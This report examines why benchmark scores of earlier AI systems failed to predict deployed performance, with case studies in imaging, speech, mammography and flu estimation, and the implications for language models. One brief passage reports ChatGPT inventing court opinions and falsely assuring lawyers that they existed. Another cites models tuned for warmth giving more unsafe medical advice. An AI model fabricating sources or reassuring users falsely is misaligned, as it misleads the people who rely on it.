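# What Earlier AI Benchmark Failures Do and Do Not Predict about Language Models

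## The earlier failures and the question they raise

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. Deployment is the use of a system by real people for real purposes. Before large language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude), many AI systems scored well on benchmarks and then performed worse, or were less useful, in hospitals, companies and public services. Such a case is a transfer failure. These cases matter again because developers of language models also publish benchmark scores, and readers want to know what those scores imply for ordinary users.

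### How developers built and tested the earlier systems

Most of the earlier systems learned a single task from a single labelled dataset. To build a system that finds pneumonia on chest X-rays, a team might collect 100,000 X-rays, each labelled with whether the patient had pneumonia, and set aside 10,000 at random. A learning program would then adjust the system's internal numbers until its answers on the other 90,000 mostly agreed with the labels. The team would score the system on the 10,000 X-rays not used in training. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) treats this split between training data and test data as the technique the whole field depends on.

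The held-out test catches a system that has only memorised its training examples, and it can be very precise. If the system gets 90% of the 10,000 X-rays right, the standard error is roughly √(0.9 × 0.1 / 10,000), or 0.3 percentage points. But that margin applies only to X-rays from the same source, because the held-out images come from the same hospitals, machines and years as the training images and have the same kinds of labelling mistakes. Finding out how accurate the system is at another hospital or in another period requires external validation, which means testing the finished system on data from that place or period.

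Benchmarks nonetheless became the main way to judge progress. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes how they grew from a tool for funding decisions into an "iron rule", under which a new method is accepted largely because it beats the best existing score. This works better than one might expect for choosing between methods. Researchers built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web data, to be as unlike the well-known image benchmark ImageNet as possible, and retrained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* reports that the designs ranked in the same order as they had on ImageNet. Accuracy figures, however, do not carry over even between similar datasets. So a benchmark can be a good guide to which of two systems is better without reliably showing how often either will be right in a new setting, which is what a prospective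 user needs to know.

Benchmarks can also lack construct validity, which is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. A system can do well on a reading test, for example, by matching words in the question to words in the passage.

### How a broadly trained language model differs

A broadly trained language model first learns to predict what comes next in a very large and varied body of text, often with images. Developers then tune it to follow instructions on many tasks, using worked examples, human ratings and automatic checks, so no single labelled dataset defines what it is trained to do.

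That also changes the test, because evaluators cannot hold out a tenth of "the task". Instead, they give the model separate sets of questions, such as exam papers, programming problems and medical cases. This is harder than the old test in one respect, since the questions need not share a source with the training data. But it is easier in another, because the training text includes much of the public web and may include the test questions or their answers, a problem called contamination. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that multiple-choice questions also let models reach correct answers through shortcuts, which inflates their scores.

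The most visible difference between earlier systems and language models is how people get access to them. Earlier systems usually reached people through an institution. A hospital, for example, bought the sepsis alarm, set it up and told nurses how to respond. Anyone with a phone can ask a language model a question in their own words, leave out relevant facts, and act on the answer without consulting a professional.

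### Five causes of transfer failure

Shortcut learning occurs when a system relies on a cue that gives the right answer on a test without the ability the test is meant to measure. For example, some chest X-ray systems picked up signs of which hospital had taken the image. Pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, so these signs helped predict it. A held-out test using images from the same hospitals cannot expose this, because the cue works there too.

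Dataset shift is a difference between the data used to train or test a system and the data it receives in use. It often combines with shortcut learning. *Identifying the Context Shift between Test Benchmarks and Production Data* argues that incomplete benchmarks make shortcuts possible. A shortcut may do no visible harm until the data change and the cue it relies on stops working.

A human baseline is the human score that researchers compare a system's score to. If the people behind the baseline were hurried or inexpert, or if the scoring rule marked down their good answers, the baseline is weak and "human-level" means less than it seems to. Researchers later disputed the baselines behind claims of human-level performance on the reading test SQuAD and in Chinese–English translation.

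Workflow misfit is a mismatch between a system's output and how people work, decide or act on it. An eye-screening system in Thai clinics was accurate on good photographs, but nurses could not always take them in the rooms they had.

A proxy objective is a measurable target that developers use in training or scoring in place of the outcome that matters. One American algorithm used predicted health costs to identify patients who needed extra care, but cost was a biased measure of illness.

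Many of the medical results use a measure called AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that a system ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose a system gives two patients with pneumonia risk scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three patients without it scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. There are six ways to pair a sick patient with a healthy one, and the system ranks the sick patient higher in all but one (0.4 against 0.6), so its AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Only the order counts, so halving every score would not change the AUC. A hospital still has to choose the score at which an alarm goes off, and it cannot work out from the AUC alone how many of those alarms will be false.

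### The record

A face recognition system's average accuracy can hide poor accuracy for some groups. One system reached 97.35% accuracy on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a benchmark of celebrity photographs. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) pointed out that an estimated 77.5% of the people in the benchmark were male and 83.5% White, and that the score was not broken down by race or gender. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) later tested 189 mostly commercial algorithms on photographs from working government systems, such as visa applications and police mugshots. Its report, *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), found that the rate of false positives, in which an algorithm matches two different people, often varied between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. Some of the most accurate search algorithms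 showed no detectable difference, and a number of algorithms from China reversed the usual pattern, with low rates on East Asian faces. That reversal fits one of the causes listed on NIST's *FRTE Demographics* page, too few faces from a group in the training data. The best-known figures in this debate come from a different task, guessing a person's sex from a photograph. On that task, *Gender Shades* found error rates of up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Grother and colleagues object to using such results as evidence about face recognition.

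The Netflix Prize was a partial success. In 2006 the company offered $1 million to anyone who could improve the accuracy of its film-rating predictions by 10%. *Big & Personal*, Amatriain's account from inside Netflix, calls rating error a "proxy question" because it was easier to measure than good recommendation. Netflix reworked two algorithms from an early entry to handle over 5 billion ratings instead of 100 million, and put them into service. It did not deploy the final winner, a blend of hundreds of models, because the extra accuracy did not seem to justify the engineering work and the company's interest had moved beyond predicting ratings.

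Google Flu Trends used web searches to estimate how many Americans were seeing a doctor for flu-like illness. Its developers searched 50 million search terms for those that best matched 1,152 data points from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). With so many more terms than data points, many were bound to match only because they also peak in winter, and the developers had to remove searches about high school basketball by hand. The first version missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which came out of season. The revised version overestimated flu in 100 of 108 weeks from August 2011, and its estimates of current flu were less accurate than CDC figures that were three weeks old. Google's changes to its search engine, such as suggesting further searches, probably contributed to these overestimates by changing what people typed.

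The speech recognition case has several causes. The usual measure is the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. On Switchboard, a set of recorded telephone calls between strangers on assigned topics, Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016), in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, reported 5.8% for Microsoft's system and 5.9% for professional transcribers. They had slipped the recordings into a transcription firm's ordinary weekly work. Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017), in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, measured human error again with more listening and checking, and their best transcriber reached 5.1%. On calls between friends and relatives, the same transcriber had an error rate of 6.8%, against 10.3% for their IBM system. They also noted that 36 of the 40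 Switchboard test speakers appeared in the training data.

Recognisers did much worse on other kinds of speech. In *WER we are and WER we think we are*, Szymański, Żelasko and colleagues (2020) tested three commercial recognisers on real call-centre conversations and found error rates of 16.5% to 19.2%. The same products had error rates of 10.2% to 11.6% on Switchboard, so part of the gap from 5.8% comes from the difference between a research system and a product, and only the rest comes from the change of speech. The best system in a 2018 competition had an error rate of 46.1% on speech from noisy dinner parties. In *Guided Source Separation Meets a Strong ASR Backend*, Kanda, Boeddeker and colleagues (2019) then tested a model that had once held the record on audiobooks. Trained on 960 hours of audiobooks, it had an error rate of 62.09% on dinner-party speech, compared with 45.14% for their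 own model, which was trained on only 40 hours of dinner-party speech.

Error rates also depend on who is speaking. Szymański and colleagues observe that the benchmarks include almost no non-native speakers. In a sample from five US cities, five speech recognisers had an average error rate of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Individual speakers' error rates still vary widely. *Investigating the effect of spontaneous speech features on by-speaker automatic speech recognition* (2026) reports an average of 9.88% for a current recogniser, with individual speakers ranging from 3.06% to 32.39%, though the sample was only thirteen people.

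The table sets these episodes beside seven others.

| Task | Test result | What happened in use | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising faces | 97.35% accuracy on celebrity photographs | On government photographs, false positives often varied 10 to over 100 times between groups | Dataset shift |
| Predicting film ratings (Netflix Prize) | 10% better than Netflix's existing system | Netflix deployed two early algorithms but not the winning blend | Proxy objective |
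| Estimating flu from searches (Google Flu Trends) | Close match to past CDC figures | Too high in 100 of 108 weeks | Dataset shift, with shortcuts |
| Transcribing conversation (Switchboard) | 5.8% word errors, against 5.9% for professionals | 16.5–19.2% for commercial products on call-centre speech | Dataset shift |
| Finding pneumonia on chest X-rays | High AUC at the hospitals that supplied the training data | Lower AUC at other hospitals | Shortcut learning |
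| Answering questions about a passage (SQuAD) | Above the human baseline | Wrong answers after small changes to the passage | Weak human baseline |
| Translating Chinese news into English | Level with human translators | Raters preferred the human versions when they saw whole documents | Weak human baseline |
| Screening for diabetic eye disease in Thailand | Specialist-level accuracy on stored photographs | The system rejected many of the photographs that nurses took | Workflow misfit |
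| Warning of sepsis (Epic Sepsis Model) | Good AUC in the developer's own figures | Much lower AUC in an outside test, with most cases missed | Proxy objective |
| Choosing patients for extra care | Accurate prediction of health costs | Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score | Proxy objective |
| Marking suspicious areas on mammograms | More cancers found in early studies | No gain in accuracy in routine practice | Workflow misfit |

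The third column mixes stronger and weaker evidence. The stronger evidence comes from real use. Google published its flu estimates, and nurses in Thailand used the eye-screening system on patients. The rows on faces, speech, X-rays, reading and translation rely on later tests with harder or more realistic material, which is weaker evidence than observing people use the system. The table includes only failures, so it can't be used to estimate a failure rate.

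Similar gaps have turned up with newer systems. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) examined 28 documented deployments of generative AI in education, healthcare and software engineering and found that systems with strong benchmark performance were often not reliably useful. These cases can show that the gap occurs, but not how common it is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which researchers tuned language models to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed about the same.

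A gap of this kind could have the same cause as one of the earlier failures, or a new one. A language model trained on much of the web has been trained on far more varied material than a system trained on one hospital's X-rays, which might make dataset shift less of a problem. When someone asks about a symptom at home, the answer can't disrupt a hospital procedure, but there is also no nurse to notice if it is wrong. Which of the five causes still operate when the public uses a language model directly?

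## Deciding what is being predicted and how much past cases can show

Before looking for any of the five causes, a reader has to decide what the score is supposed to predict. Suppose a language model answers 90% of the questions in a medical benchmark correctly, and somebody concludes that it will be good for people with health questions. That conclusion could mean three things. The level claim is that the model will also answer about 90% of the public's health questions correctly. The ranking claim is that it will do better with the public than a model that scored 80%, whatever percentage each gets right there. The benefit claim is that people who ask it will end up better off than if they had used their usual means, such as searching the web or relying on their own judgement.

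Either of these claims can be true when the other is false. If accuracy falls to 70% in use, but people who search the web reach the right answer only half the time, the level claim is false but the benefit claim may still be true. If accuracy stays at 90% and web searchers also reach 90%, the level claim is true but people gain little from using the model. The benefit claim must also specify when the benefit is measured. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* defines usefulness as a change in what a person can do, and distinguishes doing better while using the system from being more capable later without it. A student whose homework improves with a chatbot may be no more capable without it.

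### How the level can fall while the ranking holds

The most precise evidence on level and ranking comes from image recognition, where researchers can run hundreds of models on the same pictures. ImageNet tests how well a system sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a second test by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. They took photographs from Flickr, the original source, uploaded in roughly the same years. They showed these to crowd workers in grids of 48, with instructions based on the original ones, and at least ten workers judged each picture. The new test, ImageNetV2, has 10,000 pictures, enough to measure a model's accuracy to within about one percentage point.

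Every model did worse on it, mostly by 11 to 14 points, but their ranking barely changed. The best model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, a loss equal to about five years of progress in the field. AlexNet, the network that started the boom in image recognition in 2012, came 64th on both tests. The few changes near the top show that small leads can be unreliable. The model that rose from fourth place to first had trailed the leader by only 0.4 points on the original test. Researchers had retrained the models for ImageNot, but here they tested the finished models, which largely kept their order on pictures they had never processed.

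One suspicion was that researchers had spent a decade tuning their models to the old test. If so, the newest models should have lost the most accuracy on the new test, because they had the most tuning behind them. They tended to lose less, and each extra point on the old test corresponded to about 1.1 extra points on the new one. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that tuning could have lowered every model's score by a similar amount, which their method would not detect.

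They think the choice of pictures is the more likely explanation. From the same pool they made two more tests, also with checked labels, which differed in how many workers had picked each photograph. On the version where workers agreed most, average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original ImageNet. It was 3.2 points lower on the intermediate version and 11.8 points lower on the main one. So changing how correctly labelled pictures were chosen moved the average by 14 points, about the gap between the best and worst networks since AlexNet. A score such as 90% therefore depends partly on which questions are in the test. People may not notice what makes one set of questions harder for a network. In a smaller experiment on another image benchmark, CIFAR-10, humans did about as well on the new pictures as on the old ones.

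### How a new score can follow from an old one

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) asked how far this regularity extends. They trained more than 3,000 models and scored them on held-out examples from the same source as the training data and on examples that differed in some way. When they plotted one score against the other, the points often fell close to a straight line, provided they first converted the percentages to a probit scale.

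The conversion uses the normal bell curve. Φ(z) is the share of the curve that lies below z standard deviations from the middle, and Φ⁻¹ goes the other way, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% becomes about 2. This stretches the ends of the scale, where each further percentage point is harder to gain. The line is then

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = u × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + v

where u and v are the same for every model but differ from one pair of tests to another.

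As an example, we can calculate u and v from two of the ImageNet models. The best model scored 82.9% on the old test and 72.2% on the new one, which convert to 0.950 and 0.589. AlexNet scored 56.5% and 44.0%, which convert to 0.164 and −0.151. So u = (0.589 + 0.151) / (0.950 − 0.164) = 0.94, and v = 0.589 − 0.94 × 0.950 = −0.30. A third model, ResNet-152, scored 78.3% on the old test, which converts to 0.782. The line predicts 0.94 × 0.782 − 0.30 = 0.43 on the new test, or about 67%, and the model scored 67.0%. For a much older method that scored 35.1% on the old test, the line predicts about 25% on the new one, and the method scored 24.1%.

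Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how such a line could arise. Each picture has a difficulty τ, each system has a skill s, and the chance of a correct answer is Φ(s − τ). If the difficulties in a test follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the system's accuracy on the whole test is Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)). The probit scale removes the Φ, leaving a straight-line function of skill. A second test gives another straight-line function of the same skill, so the two scores must also lie on a line. If the new test is harder but its difficulties are equally spread out, the slope u is 1, the intercept v is negative, and every system's score falls by the same amount on the probit scale.

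Recht and colleagues warn against treating this as the true explanation. It is still useful because it reveals the assumption that one kind of skill determines the score on both tests. The ranking should not hold on the new data when systems reached equal scores in different ways and only some of those ways still work.

Miller and colleagues' results vary a good deal with the kind of change. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in new scores that the line accounts for, and 1 is a perfect fit.

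| Change between the two tests | Fit of the line (R²) |
|---|---|
| ImageNet to ImageNetV2 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images from later years, scored on the worst region | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs from new camera sites | 0.881 for models pretrained on ImageNet, 0.536 for models trained from scratch |
| Small photographs with random noise added | 0.44 |
| Tissue slides from a new hospital | No precise line |

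The tissue slides come from Camelyon17, a dataset used to test whether models can detect tumour in patches of tissue. Hospitals stain and scan their slides differently. Among models that were 95% accurate on slides from the familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. Averaging each model's accuracy over ten training runs did not remove this spread. Comparing two of these models on the familiar slides would therefore have given a buyer almost no help in choosing which to install elsewhere.

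It is hard to tell in advance which changes will do this. The noise result improved from 0.44 to 0.93 when Miller and colleagues used noise with the same statistical pattern as the photographs, while dividing the wildlife data differently weakened the line. Models pretrained on other data sometimes stayed on the line and sometimes left it. The image-and-text model CLIP, for example, was above it by a small margin, which researchers call effective robustness. Since language models are pretrained on very broad data, we can't assume that they all share one line. The ranking claim still looks safer than the level claim when users' requests resemble the test questions and one model leads by a wide margin. None of these experiments involved a user, so they provide no evidence for or against the benefit claim.

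### What a list of failures can establish

Reports of past deployments involve users, which is their great advantage over the image experiments. Their weakness is the selection of which cases get reported. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* argues from its 28 cases that the gap between scores and usefulness is "systematic, cross-domain, and recurring rather than anecdotal". The cases span several fields and similar problems recur, but this is another list that contains only failures.

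Suppose all 28 cases were clear failures of systems with good scores. The failure rate would be 70% if 40 such systems had gone into use, but 1% if 2,800 had, and the list would look the same either way. Also, a hospital tool that works as expected is less likely to become a published case than one that misses patients.

Even the true failure rate among high scorers would not show whether a benchmark is informative, because we would also need the rate among low scorers. If 30% of high scorers and 90% of low scorers fail, the benchmark is a valuable guide despite the many failures, but if both rates are 30%, it is useless. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* concedes that benchmarks have value for tracking progress, and calls a good score "necessary but not sufficient" evidence of usefulness where the stakes are high. The past cases support "not sufficient", but showing that a good score is necessary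 would take evidence about low scorers.

The list is also a mixture. The paper presents it as evidence about generative AI, but at least ten entries concern other things, among them Epic's sepsis tool, heart-monitor alarms in intensive care and a score for screening tenants. Some entries are not deployments. One infers from research on memory that AI summaries "plausibly" weaken learning, without a study of anyone using them. (The count itself wavers between 24, 25 and 28 in different parts of the paper.)

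Such cases can show how particular failures came about, as two of the 28 illustrate. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, learned from a small number of invented cases and the preferences of a single institution. Clinicians reportedly judged some of its recommendations "unsafe and incorrect". Lawyers relied on six court opinions that ChatGPT had made up, after it also generated false assurances that the cases existed. Watson's narrow training gives little reason to distrust a model trained on much of the web, but the invented opinions are a good reason to check a chatbot's citations, which can look right when they are wrong. Counting both cases simply as "AI failures" leaves out how each failure happened, which is the only information in them that helps with a new system.

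### Fodor's argument against benchmarks

Fodor (2025) argues more broadly in *Line Goes Up?* that benchmark scores are poor evidence of general competence in language models, for reasons inherent in benchmarking. This argument does not depend on counting deployments.

Fodor's first complaint is over-fitting, which includes both contamination and developers' habit of choosing designs and training methods that raise scores on well-known tests. On the science benchmark SciEval, GPT-4 correctly answered 65% of physics questions from the fixed, public part and 26% of newly generated ones. Fodor compares over-fitting to coaching for an IQ test, which raises the score but makes it a worse predictor of anything else.

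He also doubts that the tasks are relevant, because few benchmark makers offer evidence that a high score goes with good work on real tasks. He cites interviews with 19 policy analysts, researchers and industry professionals who had used benchmarks to make decisions. Most of them were sceptical for this reason.

The rest of Fodor's case is that models' performance is fragile. Changing the names and numbers in a set of arithmetic problems lowered their scores by 1 to 9 percentage points, and adding an irrelevant remark lowered them by up to 65. He infers that the models rely on superficial patterns instead of the structure of the problem, and he expects much the same of "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. He thinks even FrontierMath, a set of unpublished and very hard mathematics problems, may not test understanding, because models are graded only on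 the final number. AI systems now also produce proofs in which a computer checks every step, and his doubt does not apply to those.

The best reply is to accept most of this evidence but dispute the conclusions drawn from it. The ImageNet results are reassuring about tuning, because years of competition on one test set did not spoil the ranking. But they don't show how contamination affects rankings, because the ImageNet models had not trained on the test pictures. If one developer's training data contain the answers and another's do not, the ranking can be wrong as well as the scores. The SciEval drop is also hard to interpret by itself, since the new questions may just be harder, as the new photographs were for the image models.

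The arithmetic results bear mainly on the level claim. On the problems with irrelevant remarks, OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, dropped 17 points, while the worst-affected model dropped 65. That is only one comparison, but it is consistent with ImageNetV2, where stronger models also lost less.

The deeper disagreement is over whether general competence is the right thing to ask about. Fodor mentions chess programs as systems that do well at a demanding task without general intelligence, yet a chess program's rating predicts its results at chess very well. Similarly, someone who wants help with a letter to a landlord needs a model that writes such letters well, and it matters little whether the model can also reason generally. It does matter whether the request differs from the test questions in ways that cause the model to make mistakes. People do add irrelevant remarks when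 they describe a problem, so Fodor's examples are of practical interest, whatever they imply about understanding.

His complaint about relevance is the hardest to answer, because even if models keep the same ranking on new pictures, only studies of people can show whether a better score leaves people better off.

### Two generations of mammography software

Researchers have studied two generations of breast-screening software, so we can test how well an old failure predicts a new result. The early programs, known as computer-aided detection, marked suspicious spots on a mammogram, and a radiologist decided whether each mark needed follow-up.

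Computer-generated marks on mammograms looked helpful on test sets. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 earlier mammograms, 31 of them from women whose cancers came to light only between screenings. The radiologists spotted the cancer in 32.2% of readings without the marks and 42.1% with them. With the marks, they also recalled more of the women without cancer, 23.9% instead of 16.9%. The US Food and Drug Administration approved the technology in 1998, and Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, raised its payment for it in 2002. By 2008, radiologists were using it on 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population.

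Results in routine practice were different. The most thorough study of them, *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015), compared 625,625 examinations. The table shows its results beside those of an earlier American study and a recent Swedish trial. Sensitivity is the share of cancers that screening catches, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it correctly clears.

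| Software and setting | Sensitivity without → with | Specificity without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Early software, seven US facilities before and after adoption, 1998–2002 | 80.4% → 84.0% | 90.2% → 87.2% |
| Early software, 66 US facilities, 2003–2009 | 87.3% → 85.3% | 91.4% → 91.6% |
| Newer AI, Swedish trial, 2021–2022 | 73.8% → 80.5% | 98.5% → 98.5% |

At the seven facilities, biopsies rose by about 20% with the software, while the small rise in sensitivity could have been chance. Across the whole study, overall accuracy was lower with the software (AUC 0.871) than without it (0.919). Lehman and colleagues found no improvement on any measure, even after excluding each radiologist's first year with the software. Among the 107 radiologists who worked both ways, sensitivity was 83.3% with the software and 89.6% without it, though Lehman and colleagues advise caution about this subgroup result.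 Both studies used data from ordinary practice and did not assign women at random. But a third analysis, of 1.6 million mammograms and summarised in NEJM Clinician, had a similar outcome, with slightly more recalls and no change in sensitivity.

Lehman and colleagues attribute the disappointing results to differences between laboratory tests and clinical use. The early studies measured whether the software marked cancers on selected mammograms. About one case in four was a cancer in the 19-radiologist study, compared with about 5 in 1,000 examinations in the Lehman data. On the most optimistic estimate, the software would reveal one extra cancer per 1,000 women, and radiologists would have to pick it out from 2,000 to 4,000 false marks. Radiologists may also have taken the absence of a mark as a sign that nothing was wrong. In an earlier experiment, they were less likely to act on some visible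 abnormalities when the software had not marked them.

The next generation did better in a Swedish trial than this history alone might have suggested. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to the country's standard practice, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. The AI sorted mammograms into those that needed one reader and those that needed two, and also helped with detection. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports that screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, with no loss of specificity. Earlier results from the same trial, covered in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*, showed 44% less reading work for radiologists and 29% more cancers detected.

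The benefit to the women is less certain. The trial's main measure was interval cancers, which are cancers found between screening rounds. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives the rates as 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The rate with AI was 12% lower, or about 82 women against 93, but chance could easily produce a gap of that size. The trial did show, as it was designed to, that AI was not meaningfully worse on this measure.

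Together with the sensitivity figures, these rates imply that screening found about 340 cancers with AI and 260 without. That is nearly 80 more, but only about 11 fewer cancers appeared between rounds in the AI group. Some of the other extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, and some may have been growing too slowly to cause harm. Gommers and colleagues did find fewer interval cancers with unfavourable features in the AI group, which is encouraging. Larger numbers will help, and the National Health Service has begun recruiting for a trial that will invite nearly 700,000 women, according to The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

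The two generations differ in more than software quality. The Swedish AI also determined how many people read each mammogram, and it was compared with a pair of radiologists, whereas the American studies compared ordinary practice with and without the marks. The Swedish figures count cancers found up to two years later and the American figures only up to one year, so the rows of the table are not comparable. These differences make it impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from better image recognition.

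The label "AI for mammograms" was a poor basis for predicting how a new system would perform. The early software failed largely because radiologists had to find a rare useful mark among thousands of false ones. With the newer system in Sweden, false alarms did not increase and radiologists had less reading to do. This suggests, as a working rule, that a past failure predicts a new one only where its cause is present. If a language model reviews a company's software and lists 40 possible faults, of which one is real, the programmer faces much the same problem as the radiologists who used the early software. A person who asks a chatbot one question about a rash doesn't have to sort through false alarms, so the mammography failure is no reason to expect trouble there, though the answer could still be wrong for some other reason.

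## Checking whether the score rests on a shortcut

If a past failure predicts a new one only when the same cause is present, anyone judging a language model's score needs a way to check for each cause. Shortcuts are a sensible place to start because they affect what the score measures.

### Why training rewards any cue that works

A learning program has no information about which cue a person would consider the proper one, so it can learn any cue that predicts the label. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) demonstrate this with a toy example in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network easily sorted new pictures with the same layout, but it did no better than guessing once position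 no longer predicted shape, because it had learned where each shape appeared.

Counting white pixels would have worked too, since the moons were smaller. Shape, position and pixel count all give the right answer on a held-out test from the same source. To find out which rule a network uses, testers have to change one cue and leave the others alone. Varying the sizes at random, for example, makes pixel counting fail.

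Collecting more data doesn't necessarily remove shortcuts. Cows stand on grass in most photographs, however many a team gathers, and Geirhos and colleagues argue that even very large datasets usually contain numerous shortcuts. So language models may still rely on shortcuts, even though they were trained on much of the web.

### Pneumonia X-rays from three hospital systems

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. They trained the same kind of model on NIH X-rays, on Mount Sinai X-rays and on both together, and kept the Indiana X-rays for testing pneumonia detection.

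| Source of training X-rays | AUC on held-out X-rays from the same source | AUC elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 at Mount Sinai, 0.725 in Indiana |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 at NIH, 0.756 in Indiana |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.815 in Indiana |

The network's highest AUC, 0.931 on X-rays from both sources combined, is also the most misleading. When Zech and colleagues scored the same network on each source separately, its AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. It did better on the combined set because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH ones.

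A system could get a high AUC from that difference alone. Mount Sinai supplied 91.5% of the X-rays with pneumonia from these two sources, but only 20.1% of those without it. A system that ignored the lungs could rank every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one. Given a random pair, one X-ray with pneumonia and one without, it would rank them correctly if the first came from Mount Sinai and the second from NIH. The chance of that is 0.915 × 0.799, or 0.73. In another 25% of pairs, both X-rays come from the same source, and a tie counts as half a success. The AUC is therefore about 0.73 + 0.13 = 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for this rule on their test images.

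The researchers then varied the strength of the shortcut by changing the share of pneumonia cases that came from Mount Sinai. Each new dataset had 10,000 patients from each source and the same overall rate of pneumonia. With the cases split evenly, the network's AUC was 0.739 on held-out X-rays from the same sources and 0.732 in Indiana. With 99% of the cases from Mount Sinai, its AUC was 0.899 on the held-out X-rays and 0.641 in Indiana. The stronger shortcut improved the held-out result but apparently left the network worse at finding pneumonia, although the Indiana figures are imprecise because they rest on only 39 cases.

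Technicians place a metal token on the patient to mark left and right, and its style differed between hospitals. Removing the token from the images would not have solved the problem, because most regions of an NIH image were enough for a network trained to identify the hospital to recognise the source. That network was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays.

### COVID-19 X-rays from different sources

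In 2020, several teams reported that their systems could detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. Many had taken their positive X-rays from one source and their negative ones from another, so any consistent difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis. Joseph Janizek, who studied these systems, said in a 2021 article from the University of Washington's Allen School that this allows a system "to just learn to recognize datasets".

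DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a system. Their positive examples were 408 images from journal figures and websites, and their negative examples came from 112,120 older NIH X-rays. On X-rays from Spanish hospitals, the networks lost half their predictive performance. To test one suspected shortcut, DeGrave and colleagues swapped the left–right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the negative image and fell about 280-fold for the positive one. Swapping random patches of the same size had a significantly smaller effect.

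In a similar experiment, *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues, 2021) trained a network to distinguish COVID-19 from other pneumonia. The COVID-19 X-rays were German and the other pneumonia X-rays were American. The network's AUC was 1.00 on held-out images from those sources and 0.38 on images from others. Since 0.38 is worse than guessing, cues that had worked in training must have been misleading on the new images. When both kinds of X-ray came from the same Spanish region, the figures were 0.96 and 0.63. DeGrave and colleagues also found that taking both groups from one region did not remove the gap.

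Published systems had the same weakness as these rebuilt ones. *The pitfalls of using open data to develop deep learning solutions* (2021) tested three of them and found that their performance dropped steeply on X-rays from outside their usual test data. The weakness probably harmed few patients. DeGrave told the Allen School that clinical use of such models was probably "rare or nonexistent", partly because doctors diagnosed COVID-19 with laboratory tests.

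### Shortcuts that work at every hospital

Testing a system at another hospital exposes a shortcut only if the cue stops working there, and DeGrave and colleagues warn that it may not. Their networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals as well as familiar ones. If either is associated with COVID-19 in both places, a system can rely on it and still pass the external test.

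Chest drains are a clear example. Doctors insert a drain to treat a pneumothorax, in which air escapes around the lung and makes it collapse, so many X-rays that show a pneumothorax also show a drain. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reports that a network detected pneumothorax with an AUC of 0.81 overall, 0.85 on X-rays with drains and 0.77 on those without. The same pattern appeared in a second dataset. Zech and colleagues point out that patients who arrive at an emergency department with a collapsed lung do not have a drain yet. A network could therefore do well at every hospital but perform worst on the patients who need the diagnosis.

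Researchers can detect such cues without data from a second hospital by destroying the information that should matter. *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization* does this by training and testing networks on shuffled images. It estimates that shortcuts alone produced an average AUC of about 0.73 across several datasets, compared with the 0.5 expected from images with no usable information.

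### Shortcuts in text

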